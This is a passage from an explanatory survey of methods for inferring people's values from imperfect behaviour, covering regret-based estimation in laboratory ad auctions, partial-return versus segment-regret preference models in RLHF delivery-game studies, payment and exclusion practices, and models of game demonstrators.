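Participants entered and left the market less often than they should have. This tendency, which Salz and Vespa call inertia, was a less dramatic departure from the model but did more damage. Salz and Vespa report in the published version of their study that it can lead to large prediction errors. An analyst who assumes optimal behaviour has to explain inertia through rewards, even when people are merely slow to change. If a firm stays in the market despite an attractive payment for leaving, she will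 tend to overestimate the value of being in the market. If a firm stays out when it should enter, she will tend to overestimate the entry fee.

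## Repeated advertising auctions: recovering values from bidders who keep adjusting

When someone searches for car insurance, the search engine company auctions the places beside the results to advertisers. The same advertisers may compete thousands of times a day, and they can change their bids whenever they like. The company can see every bid but doesn't know what a click is worth to any advertiser. Inferring that value is harder than in a timber sale, because the bids may never settle into the equilibrium that the usual formulas assume.

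In *An experimental evaluation of bidders' behavior in ad auctions* (2014), Noti, Nisan and Yaniv built a laboratory version with assigned values. They put 120 participants into groups of five, and each group played 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. Within each group, they randomly assigned the bidders values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click. Every bidder won a place on the page, with click rates of 38%, 29%, 20%, 11% and 2% from the top place to the bottom. The experimenters paid participants a fixed fee plus an amount proportional to their coins.

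The highest bidder always got the top place, the second highest the next one, and so on. Half the groups used the generalised second-price auction (the "next-bid rule"), which search companies commonly use. For each click, a bidder pays the bid of the person one place below her. Under this rule she can gain by bidding less than her value. If all five people bid their values, the top bidder earns 38% × (45 − 39) = 2.28 coins per auction on average. If she lowers her bid to 30, she drops to third place and earns 20% × (45 − 27) = 3.60.

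The other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, or "truthful rule". Each step up the page brings a bidder nine more clicks per hundred auctions, and for each extra click she pays the bid of the person she pushes down. A step is therefore worth taking only if she values a click at more than that person's bid. If she bids her value, she takes every step that is worth taking and no others, so no other bid can do better, whatever her rivals do.

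Under each rule, the experimenters told half the groups what a click was worth to each participant. The other groups had to work it out from their earnings, which is closer to the situation of people acting on their own values.

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, report that the bids never settled and that participants changed them more often as the session went on. This was true even under the truthful rule with stated values, where a participant could have typed in her value and done nothing for the next 25 minutes. The best places still mostly went to the people with the highest values. On a scale where the worst possible ordering scores 0 and the best scores 100, groups scored above 80 towards the end, while a random ordering would score 50. The bids therefore contained a lot of information about values, even though they were not in equilibrium.

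### Hindsight regret

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, proposed a weaker assumption. Over a long series of auctions, they suppose, a bidder does about as well as she would have done by sticking to one fixed bid, even if someone chose the best such bid for her afterwards. Her shortfall is her hindsight regret, which has nothing to do with how she feels about it. For a bidder with value v,

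Regret(v) = max over b of Σ U_t(b; v) − Σ U_t(b_t; v)

Here b_t is her actual bid in auction t, and U_t(b; v) is what a bid of b would have earned her in that auction, given the other bids. The first sum is the total for the best fixed bid, and the second is her actual total.

Bidders in equilibrium have no hindsight regret, but bidders who are not in equilibrium can also have very little. The learning model that Bajari and Hortaçsu tried on the Houston bids required the analyst to know how bidders learn, but this method doesn't. The analyst doesn't know v, but she can calculate the regret for each v she considers possible and use the one that makes regret smallest as her estimate.

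Suppose three auctions each sell one ad slot, and the winner gets one click and pays the highest rival bid. The highest rival bids are 10, 20 and 30. Our bidder bids 25, 15 and 25, so she wins only the first auction and pays 10. The analyst has to decide whether a click is worth 24 or 36 to her.

| Candidate value | What she earned | What the best fixed bid would have earned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
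| 24 | 14 | 14 + 4 = 18 | 4 |
| 36 | 26 | 26 + 16 + 6 = 48 | 22 |

If her value is 24, she made one small mistake by missing a click she could have bought for 20. If it is 36, she missed two profitable clicks, so the analyst chooses 24.

With more candidate values, three auctions would not be enough to choose one, because every value from 10 to 20 gives zero regret. Nisan and Noti used the last 750 auctions of each session, and a single value gave the least regret for all but one of the 120 bidders.

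The range also depends on how much the analyst thinks the bidder may have lost through bad bidding. If our bidder may have lost up to 5 coins, her value could be anything from 5 to 25. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, follows Nekipelov and colleagues in treating the value and the regret as two unknowns, and suggests choosing the value that requires the least regret. This method separates what the bidder wants from her mistakes by assuming she made as few mistakes as possible.

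### How close the estimates came

Nisan and Noti tried every whole number from 1 to 60 as each participant's value, then compared the estimates with the assigned values. They measured the typical error as a percentage of the true value (a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight). Under the truthful rule, the conventional method takes the average bid as the estimate, since a rational bidder bids her value. Its error was 23.38%, and the least-regret method's was 23.37%.

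Under the next-bid rule, the least-regret method had an error of 25.51%. A conventional method that assumes a bidder's average bid is her best response to the bids she faced had an error of 28.94%. Another, which assumes that every auction is in a particular equilibrium, had an error of 30.60%. Only the difference between the least-regret and equilibrium methods was statistically significant, and much of it came from an adjustment to the data. The bids fitted the equilibrium in only 13.3% of auctions, so Nisan and Noti followed the usual practice of adjusting the data slightly to make them fit. Without this adjustment, the equilibrium method's error would have been 26.80%.

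None of these methods did very well. Guessing 30.5 for every bidder, the middle of the range from 1 to 60, would have given an error of about 27.5%. Both equilibrium methods did worse than that, and the least-regret method did better by two percentage points under the next-bid rule and four under the truthful one. The comparison is a little unfair to the methods, because the true values happened to average 33, close to that guess, and because a constant guess doesn't distinguish between bidders, whereas the least-regret estimates tended to be higher for people with higher values.

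### People with low values bid less rationally

In the second half of the session, participants as a whole earned 10 to 20% less than they would have with the best fixed bid, depending on the condition. This is fairly good for people who never stopped changing their bids. But those with a value of 21 earned over 50% less, while those with a value of 45 earned under 6% less.

The estimates went wrong in the same places. Under the truthful rule, the error was about 40% for the lowest value and 13% for the highest. Under the next-bid rule, the least-regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average, giving about 29 coins instead of 21.

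These participants were bidding too high. A person with a value of 21 should usually accept the bottom place, which gets one click in every 50 auctions. Nisan and Noti suggest that people found this frustrating and kept trying to win. If they enjoyed winning for its own sake, the higher estimates may be partly right, as with bidder 12 in Houston.

Because the values were assigned at random, the people who got 21 were not less educated or less careful to begin with. Something about having that value made them bid worse. Since 21 was the lowest value in every group, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a low value from the effect of a low rank. A group with values of 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 would help separate the two.

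The percentages make the difference look larger than it was. Suppose everyone else bids truthfully under the truthful rule. The person with a value of 21 can earn 0.42 coins per auction in the bottom place and loses 0.54 coins by ending up one place too high. The person with a value of 45 can earn 6.30 coins at the top and also loses 0.54 by ending up one place too low. That loss is 129% of the first person's attainable earnings and 9% of the second's. A Boltzmann model with one β for everyone would therefore predict a large gap in percentages. It would not obviously predict a gap in coins, but Nisan and Noti note that low-value participants lost more in coins too, though by a smaller margin.

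Random mistakes may also explain some of the bias in the estimates, since a person who belongs in the bottom place can only err upwards. If they were the only cause, though, the method should underestimate high values about as much as it overestimates low ones. Under the next-bid rule, it overestimated the three lowest values but showed no clear bias for the two highest. So people with low values probably had an extra tendency to overbid, which a single rationality model for everyone leaves out. Correcting for this tendency would be circular, because it depends on the value the analyst is trying to infer.

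### Averaging over the candidates

The least-regret method picks one value even when many others fit almost as well. In a companion paper, Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, instead take a weighted average of all the candidates, giving less weight to those that imply more regret:

estimate = Σ v × exp(−λ × regret(v)) / Σ exp(−λ × regret(v))

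In this formula, regret is the average per round. The weights have the same exponential form as in the Boltzmann model, but they apply to a whole series of actions rather than a single choice. The method assumes that people are less likely to behave in ways that leave them with more regret. When λ is very large, it gives the least-regret estimate. At λ = 0, it ignores the behaviour and returns the middle of the range.

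Nisan and Noti illustrate the method with one of twelve games that the economists Selten and Chmura had run with paid participants. The first player chooses Up or Down, and the second chooses Left or Right. Down pays the first player 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up pays her an unknown amount x against Left and nothing against Right. In one session, the first players chose Down 89% of the time, and the second players chose Left 68% of the time.

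The regret is smallest at x = 13, where it is 0.12 per round. At x = 10 it is only 0.33, because a person who has little to gain from Up loses little by nearly always choosing Down. At x = 16 it rises to 1.47, since she would usually be giving up 16 to get 9. Values below 13 are therefore more plausible than values above it. With λ = 3 the weighted average is 10.2, compared with a true payoff of 10 and an estimate of 13.7 from the equilibrium method.

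Selten and Chmura's data cover 108 sessions of 200 rounds each. Nisan and Noti hid one payoff at a time and estimated it from the players' behaviour and the other payoffs. They also applied the new method to all 1,500 advertising auctions. The table gives the typical errors, in coins for the auctions and in payoff points for the games.

| Method | Auctions, truthful rule | Auctions, next-bid rule | Selten and Chmura's games |
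|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6.46 | 9.73 and 9.87 (two methods) | 3.41 |
| Least regret | 6.26 | 8.02 | 3.25 |
| Quantal regret | 4.22 | 5.09 | 2.29 |

Guessing 30.5 for every bidder would give an error of 8.85 coins, so quantal regret does get useful information from the bids. It helped most with the participants whose values the older method had estimated least accurately. For participants with a value of 21, the error fell from 9.31 to 4.16 coins under the truthful rule and from 10.06 to 4.72 under the next-bid rule. But quantal regret still tended to overestimate low values.

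It was also less accurate for participants who had to work out their own value. Under the next-bid rule, the error was 6.17 coins for them and 3.71 for participants who were told their value. Under the truthful rule, the errors were 4.44 and 3.98, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The analyst has to choose the range of candidate values, and this choice sometimes determines the estimate. If a bidder under the truthful rule always holds the top place while the next bid stays at 39, any value above 39 gives her no regret. With a large λ, the estimate is roughly the average of the values from 39 up to the analyst's limit, which is 49.5 if the limit is 60 and 79.5 if it is 120. Real participants changed positions more than this, which narrows down their values. For the games, Nisan and Noti used a range from 0 to 22, the lowest and highest actual payoffs. The method still did well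 when they widened the range, but an analyst in the field would rarely start with a range this good.

The older method, least regret, was more accurate than quantal regret in one case. In some of the games, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. When an analyst uses this fact, the error is 1.66 points with least regret and 1.94 with quantal regret.

### Models that predict equally well may not infer equally well

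Methods that assume people are rational are fairly easy to beat, so Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, compared quantal regret with four models from behavioural economics on the same games. Quantal regret had an error of 2.32 points, against 3.41 for the fully rational model. The logit equilibrium model, one of the four, had done very badly on the Houston bids, but here its error was 2.82. The best of the four assumes that each player remembers a sample of twelve of her opponents' past moves and responds optimally to it. Its error was 2.39, which was not significantly different from quantal regret's.

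All four behavioural models came within three points of the true payoff slightly more often than quantal regret did, but they also made large errors more often. They had some advantage because their parameters, such as the sample of twelve, came from fitting the same experiment with the payoffs known.

Selten and Chmura had earlier run a forward test of the four models, using the payoffs to predict what people would do, and found no significant differences between the models. In Noti's inverse test, the two models based on sampling were significantly more accurate than one of the others. A researcher who chose among the models by how well they predict behaviour would therefore have had no reason to prefer the ones that were better at inferring payoffs.

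### Using the corrections outside the laboratory

Nisan and Noti also tried to correct the least-regret and equilibrium estimates directly. An analyst can see which place on the page a bidder usually gets, even if she doesn't know the bidder's value. For each place, they calculated how much each method overestimated or underestimated bidders' values on average, then removed that bias. For bidders who usually came last under the next-bid rule, they divided the least-regret estimate by 1.37, so an estimate of 28.8 coins became 21. The correction significantly improved all three methods.

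However, they calculated the factor of 1.37 from the true values of the same bidders whose estimates they were correcting, so they treat the improvement as an upper bound on what such a correction could achieve. Calculating the factor from half the groups and applying it to the other half would have been a stricter test. But an analyst in the field doesn't have the true values. She would have to use a factor from the laboratory and assume that advertisers who usually come last overbid by as much as participants with 21 coins did.

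Researchers cannot check this assumption with field data because, as Noti points out, the data do not include bidders' true values. Nekipelov and colleagues, for example, applied the least-regret method to Microsoft's advertising auctions and found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated values, but they could not compare those estimates with the true values.

Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, used a different check on two weeks of bids from Microsoft's Bing search engine. They estimated each advertiser's value per click and tested how well it helped predict her later bids. Quantal regret gave more stable value estimates than least regret. Models in which advertisers learn gradually predicted bids better than models in which they always respond optimally to the latest conditions.

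The predictions improved further when Noti and Syrgkanis assumed that advertisers care about having their ads seen as well as clicked. In the laboratory, the experimenters paid only for clicks, so the analyst had to estimate only one value for each person. A real advertiser may value both, and an analyst who predicts the advertiser's bids well may still misjudge how much the advertiser values each.

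## The delivery-driver studies: teaching a reward function, then asking for preferences

Bidders reveal their values through their own actions. Researchers who train AI systems often instead show people two examples of a system's behaviour, ask which is better, and infer a reward function from the answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies use it to train chatbots. It also needs a rationality model, one that links a person's values to the example they say is better.

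Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested two such models with a delivery game whose rewards they had set. A van moves one square at a time around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the trip. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin earns $1, and a roadblock costs an extra $1. Coins stay where they are, so the van can collect the same one repeatedly, but at best this cancels the cost of moving.

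The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They taught participants the rules a few at a time, let them drive on practice maps, and told them the goal was to make as much money as possible for the van. After two drives on the main map, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long. Participants could answer left, right, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers left out the "can't tell" answers.

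### Two ways to judge a path

Almost all RLHF research at the time assumed that people add up the rewards along each path and tend to prefer the larger total. This total is the path's partial return. The partial-return model is the Boltzmann model applied to it:

P(path 1 preferred) = logistic(partial return of path 1 − partial return of path 2)

Here logistic(x) means 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is 50% when x is zero and approaches 100% as x grows. The formula has no separate β because changing the scale of the rewards has the same effect as changing β.

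Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge the quality of the driving instead. Let V be the most money the van can still make from a given square. Then

Segment regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

This is the money lost by taking the path rather than driving as well as possible. (The hindsight regret of the advertising auctions compared a bidder with the best single fixed bid, which is a much lower standard.) The segment-regret model has the same form as the other one, but people tend to prefer the path with less regret:

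P(path 1 preferred) = logistic(regret of path 2 − regret of path 1)

Suppose the van is five moves from the destination on ordinary road. The last move earns $50 and the four before it cost $1 each, so V(start) is $46. On the first path, the van drives three squares towards the destination. On the second, it moves one square away from the destination onto a coin, moves back, and then moves onto the coin again.

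| Path | Partial return | V(end) | Segment regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three squares towards the destination | −3 | 49 | 46 − 46 = 0 |
| Coin, back, coin | 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 45 | 46 − 44 = 2 |

The partial-return model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the van that plays with the coin, whereas the segment-regret model predicts that 88% will prefer the van that makes progress.

A partial return leaves out where the path ends. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, because only the second has been penalized for damage so far.

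The difference between the models matters most for systems that act over many steps. Chatbot training usually treats each reply as a single step, so most of the difference does not appear there.

### Predicting the judgements

For the forward test, the researchers gave each model the true rewards and used cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, to measure how well it predicted 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The last column of the table converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the person's answer.

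| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Segment regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Flexible mixture of the two | 0.55 | 58% |

Segment regret had the lower loss, and over 1,812 judgements the gap is too large to attribute to chance. But neither model was much better than guessing, partly because people sometimes answered "same", and no model here can get a loss below 0.69 on those answers. The researchers also chose many pairs because the two models disagree on them, so the losses don't show how well either model would predict judgements about ordinary pairs.

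The mixture has separate weights for the start, the rewards along the way and the end, all fitted to people's preferences. Pure segment regret gives all three equal weight, with a minus sign for the start. The fitted weights were −0.53, 1.0 and 0.94, so people cared about the end almost as much as in pure segment regret but only half corrected for the start, giving a driver some credit for having started in a good place. For the coin example, where both paths start on the same square, the fitted mixture predicts that about 65% of people will prefer the van that makes progress.

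*SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from such comparisons, objects that the segment-regret model assumes people understand the environment well enough to know what good behaviour would achieve. It proposes a model between segment regret and partial return. The delivery game is a reasonable test of this objection, because Knox and colleagues designed it so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. Segment regret still predicted people's preferences better than partial return did, though a rough guess at the best route may be good enough in a game this small.

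### Recovering the rewards

For the inverse test, Knox and colleagues gave an algorithm the judgements but not the rewards. It searched for the dollar values of six game features that made the judgements most likely under one model or the other. The researchers then worked out the best way to drive under the inferred values and scored that driving with the true values, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. Because the test scores only the driving, an inferred reward function can pass even if its dollar values are wrong.

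With all 1,812 judgements, both models led to nearly perfect driving. But when the researchers split the judgements into 20 sets of about 90, or 50 sets of about 36, segment regret led to nearly perfect driving more often, and its average scores were significantly higher.

The partial-return model did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data for it. With just the first batch of 1,437 judgements, the segment-regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than driving at random.

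The failure comes from comparing paths of equal length. Suppose the algorithm adds $2 to the reward for every move, so that an ordinary move earns $1 instead of costing $1. Each three-move path gains $6, so the difference between any two paths stays the same and the partial-return model predicts the same judgements. The judgements therefore cannot be used to tell which version is right. But a van that earns $1 per move should never deliver anything, because it can make more money by driving around forever.

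To fix this, the researchers collected 375 more judgements, including pairs in which one trip ended early. When they took out just the early-ending trips, the score went back to −12.7.

The segment-regret model doesn't need this help. If the van were rewarded for driving around, every move towards the destination would be a mistake, and people who judge by regret would answer differently. Knox and colleagues prove that if people follow this model, unlimited judgements from them always contain enough information to find the best behaviour, and that this isn't guaranteed for partial return. But in simulations where one model generated the judgements and the algorithm assumed the other, wrongly assuming segment regret did more damage than wrongly assuming partial return.

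A correct reward function should also work on maps the algorithm has never seen. The researchers tested the inferred rewards on 100 new maps with the same true rewards and found no statistically significant difference between the models. Segment regret's advantage on the original map is therefore weaker evidence that it recovers the true rewards.

A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), helps explain why the partial-return assumption often works in practice even though it fits people badly. If people judge by regret and a sufficiently flexible algorithm assumes partial return, the number it learns for each move is minus that move's regret. In the coin example, it would learn −1 for moving onto the coin, which costs the van nothing, and 0 for each move towards the destination, which actually costs $1. A van that maximises these numbers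 drives perfectly, since only perfect driving avoids every penalty. But the numbers rate moves rather than giving the values of coins and roads, so they would be out of date if someone moved the destination.

One way to avoid choosing between the models is to compare whole trips. If two trips start on the same square, run to the end and involve no chance, then V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is zero, so the two models make identical predictions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories partly because partial-return labels for shorter pieces don't match human judgements. However, judgements of whole trips give less information about which moves were good.

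### Changing the answers while the rewards stay the same

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried three ways of changing people's judgements to fit a preference model, using the same delivery game and rewards. The table gives the percentage of judgements that each model predicted correctly, first for a control group and then for people whom the researchers had steered towards that model. The second and fourth experiments used the same 500 pairs, but the first and third used different ones, so it is safest to compare results within a row.

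| What the researchers changed | People per group | Partial return | Segment regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the statistic for each path | 39 and 43 (control 42) | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to use the model | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained them, then switched to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

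In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return beside it, 43 saw its segment regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but many evidently did. The experiment is only a proof of concept, because a researcher who could calculate the numbers would already know the reward.

The control group may overlap with the participants in the 2022 study. It had 50 people, 42 in a first stage and 8 in a second, and the second stage produced 375 judgements, the same number as in the 2022 study. If these are the same people, their answers are not independent support for segment regret.

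The first experiment also raises a doubt about the earlier result. While they practised driving, all its participants, including the control group, saw a figure called "opportunity cost", which is segment regret under another name. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues followed the earlier study's teaching procedure, so the people in that study may have seen the figure too, and might have judged by regret partly because it had drawn their attention to it. But people seem to lean towards regret even without this hint. In the training experiment, the control group saw only the "score so far", which is partial return, and segment regret still predicted their answers much better than partial return did, by 68.8% to 53.7%.

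In the training experiment, participants learned to calculate one of the statistics and practised on sample pairs with feedback. The researchers also changed the question for the trained groups, asking people trained in partial return which path had the highest score so far. That question has a correct answer, so their 75.5% partly measures how well people add up small numbers, and it isn't clear that their answers were still preferences. When the researchers asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score was better, this group averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). People trained in regret averaged 6.3.

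Next, the researchers trained new groups in the delivery game, then had them judge paths in a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret made no difference to how well people's judgements fitted the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people. Those trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, but their average was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 means very difficult, which suggests they weren't exhausted. The training may instead have had little room to improve the fit, since the control group's judgements already fitted segment regret 73% of the time.

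Changing only the question had smaller effects. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly move them towards regret.

The researchers also tried rewording the question in a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random place. A good decision can turn out badly in this version, so judging the decision differs from judging the result. They asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to make them think about where the van ended up. The new wording instead moved people significantly towards judging the decision.

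All the groups after the first experiment were very small. The statistical tests treat each judgement as separate evidence, but about 500 judgements from 10 people are weaker evidence about people in general than 500 judgements from 500 people would be. The large effects of training are still believable, but the effects of wording could depend heavily on who happened to be in each group.

A better fit did not always lead to better inferences about the reward. Training in partial return made people's judgements fit that model much better, but the rewards the algorithm inferred from them often led to poor driving. The random pairs in this experiment included too few early-ending trips, so the problem of the constant came back. When the researchers added 50 suitable pairs with computer-generated answers, the driving improved. In the spaceship game, training in regret did not improve the fit,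 but the rewards inferred from those judgements led to nearly perfect driving more often than the control group's did.

How well a rationality model fits therefore depends partly on the training, the screen and the question. An engineer who plans to rely on a model that did well in one of these studies should keep the interface the same or test the model again. She also has to be careful not to change people's values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change only how people express their values, and in the delivery game they can check the answers against rewards they chose. But if an engineer trains people to judge a robot in their own kitchen and their answers change, she can't tell whether they are expressing the same values more clearly or giving the answers she taught them.

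### The participants never earned the van's money

Neither study paid people according to their answers or the van's earnings in the game, such as the $50 for reaching the destination. Knox and colleagues paid everyone $5, which they chose so that a typical participant would earn $15 an hour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid flat fees of $5 for the first experiment, $7.50 for the training study and $3.75 for the wording study.

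The rewards were therefore taught rather than induced. They fail Smith's saliency condition, which requires pay to depend on what a participant does. In Smith's comparison, a participant with no right to claim money from the experimenter has no more reason to want the rewards than an investor has to want Chrysler shares that carry no claim on the company's earnings or assets.

The studies also do poorly on dominance, because they offer no reward for careful answers that would outweigh boredom. Someone who clicks through the pairs in half the time gets the same $5 and doubles her hourly wage. Nonsatiation hardly applies, because participants receive none of the van's dollars. The studies seem to meet only the privacy condition, since participants worked alone and had no one else's earnings to envy.

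Knox and colleagues describe their design as one in which researchers teach participants a measure of success, pay them to pursue it, or both. Teaching can work, since people try hard to win board games without being paid, and the judgements in these studies clearly responded to the rewards. But a strange answer is harder to interpret here than under a proper payment scheme, where an economist could reasonably call it a mistake. In these studies, it could also mean that the participant didn't care about the van, or cared about something else.

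It is harder to pay people for judgements than for bids. If the researchers paid participants for choosing the path with the higher partial return, those who wanted the money would follow the partial-return model, and the experiment would show only that people respond to payment. Paying them for choosing the path with lower regret would have the same problem. The researchers could instead pay participants for their own driving, which would give them a reason to care about the rewards, and then ask for unpaid judgements. Or they could use each person's judgements to train an algorithm that drives a van, and pay that person a share of what the van earned. This would give participants a stake in their answers without telling them how to choose, although some might start guessing how the algorithm works.

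Flat payment is common in related research. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Eight of the studies did not mention incentives, and 41 mentioned a base payment but no bonus. Fifty-two included bonuses, usually tied to performance.

Only five of the 97 discussed how the researchers explained the pay to participants, although a bonus also fails the saliency condition if participants misunderstand it. In one study, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would get a $2 bonus for thorough work, then gave it to everyone. This doesn't weaken the incentive as long as participants believe the announcement, but a reader who knew only what participants received would misjudge the incentive.

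Kaur and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2023 and left out tasks meant to improve an AI model, so their figures don't cover preference studies like the two here. The figures still suggest that readers often can't tell from a published paper whether participants had a financial reason to pursue the goal they were given.

### Removing the people who preferred the sheep

Knox and colleagues collected data from 143 people and used 50 of them. They removed 58 who scored poorly on a quiz about the rules. This exclusion is easy to defend, because someone who doesn't know the rewards can't act on them. Of the 85 who passed, they removed 35 who at least once preferred a path that hit a sheep over one that didn't, which they took as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding.

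That is 41% of the people who had shown they understood the game, and one wrong answer was enough to exclude someone. Suppose a participant gives the wrong answer 5% of the time and sees ten pairs in which only one path hits a sheep. She has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake, so the rule can easily remove people who are only a little careless. It would also remove someone who thought hitting the sheep was funny. Her answer would reflect a value of her own that the assigned reward had failed to override, which violates Smith's dominance condition.

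The comparison between partial return and segment regret is probably still valid, since both models predict that people will avoid the sheep. The data are a bigger problem for the Boltzmann part of both models. Suppose one path hits a sheep and the other ends a few squares from the destination. With the weights that Knox and colleagues fitted to the remaining 50 people, the mixture model puts the chance of someone preferring the path with the sheep at less than one in a trillion. But 35 of 85 people preferred such a path at least once.

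Modeling people who make occasional careless mistakes, whatever the stakes, requires a fixed chance of a random answer. Some earlier RLHF work set this chance at 10%. Knox and colleagues tried adding it to their model and were surprised that it didn't improve the fit. This may well be because the exclusion rule had already removed everyone who made the most obvious mistakes of this kind.

Exclusions can also make groups less comparable. In the training study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group, and recruited replacements until each group had ten. Fewer people may have been removed from the regret group because its training taught the game better. But the final control group contained only the roughly half of its recruits who passed the checks, while the regret group contained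 nearly all of its recruits, so differences between the two groups may not come only from the training. In the wording study, the researchers removed 33 of 60 people. They lost the excluded data from the first experiment, so they don't know how many people they removed from it.

An engineer who wants to learn people's own values can still quiz them on how a system works. But she can't use the sheep rule, because it requires her to know in advance which outcome people should hate, and that is part of what she is trying to find out.

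## Games with a known score: testing models of demonstrators and learning their biases

In the delivery studies, participants judged how someone else had driven a van. Most IRL research instead uses demonstrations, in which a person does the task herself and each action affects what she can do next. Video games are convenient for testing models of demonstrators because the score or the goal stated in the rules can serve as the known reward.

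A player in a game can make kinds of mistakes that a bidder in a single auction can't. She may have the right goal and choose sensibly given her beliefs, but be wrong about what the buttons do. She may also have a bad habit that she repeats whenever she reaches the same point in the game. The usual Boltzmann model allows for neither, since it assumes that she knows what her actions lead to and that each mistake is independent of the last.

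### Wrong beliefs about the controls

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studied wrong beliefs with Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Twelve people, with an average age of 24, read the rules and played 9 to 18 practice games. Each then played 45 games alone and 45 with a computer's help, in an order that varied between participants. The flags could be in any of nine places. The game gives a large bonus for landing between them and a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds, and also penalises speed, tilt and moving away from the site.

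Without help, people crashed a lot. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), their average response to "I didn't crash" was 1.17. But their average response to a statement that they understood how to complete the task was 6.42, so the crashes probably weren't due to having the wrong goal.

Reddy and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but change how they calculate the value of an action:

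Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Here R is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state s′, and γ discounts future rewards. T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′. IRL researchers usually take T from the real physics of the game, but Reddy and colleagues use the player's beliefs about the physics, which they estimate by searching for the T that makes her actions most likely, given the known reward.

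One landing site would not be enough for this, because if the flags never moved, the algorithm could explain a player's actions by attributing to her the belief that every button takes her straight to the flags. When the flags move, the same beliefs about the buttons have to explain her actions at all nine sites. Handing out new value cards in an experiment has a similar benefit.

People's actions best fit the belief that the game was slower than it really was, with weaker gravity. To help them, the computer worked out where each button press would have taken the lander in the slower game, then took the action that came closest to this in the real one. With this help, people landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

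This is decent evidence that players' mistakes had a pattern, but weaker evidence that false beliefs caused it. A player who knows how fast the lander falls but can't react in time would also do better in a slower game. Unassisted players took 18 actions a minute, compared with 84 when they had help. The help also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which is useful to a slow player whatever she believes. Showing players where the lander will be one second later could separate the two explanations, because it should help people who misjudge gravity more than people who react slowly.

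Reddy and colleagues tested reward recovery on a simulated demonstrator, not on their human players. The demonstrator moved around a 7-by-7 grid and was mistaken about what the buttons did, so the one it took for "left" might move it down. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes the demonstrator knows the controls, failed to learn the reward. When the researchers first estimated the demonstrator's beliefs from tasks with known rewards and gave these estimates to the algorithm, it learned the reward accurately. An algorithm that estimated the beliefs and the reward together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method. The simulated demonstrator had exactly the kind of error the method is designed to estimate, which a real person may not have.

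### Making the same mistake again

Suppose there are two routes to an office, and the Boltzmann model predicts that a commuter will take the better one, B, on 73% of days. She takes route A every day from Monday to Thursday. Most people would expect her to take A again on Friday, but the model still gives B a 73% chance because it treats each day's error as independent of the others.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use a similar example to argue that people choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation, and then tend to stick to it. They apply the exponential formula to policies instead of separate actions:

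P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

In a simple version of this idea, 73% of commuters settle on B and 27% on A, and everyone follows their habit nine days out of ten. After four days of A, the observer can be almost certain this commuter is in the A group and should give A about a 90% chance on Friday.

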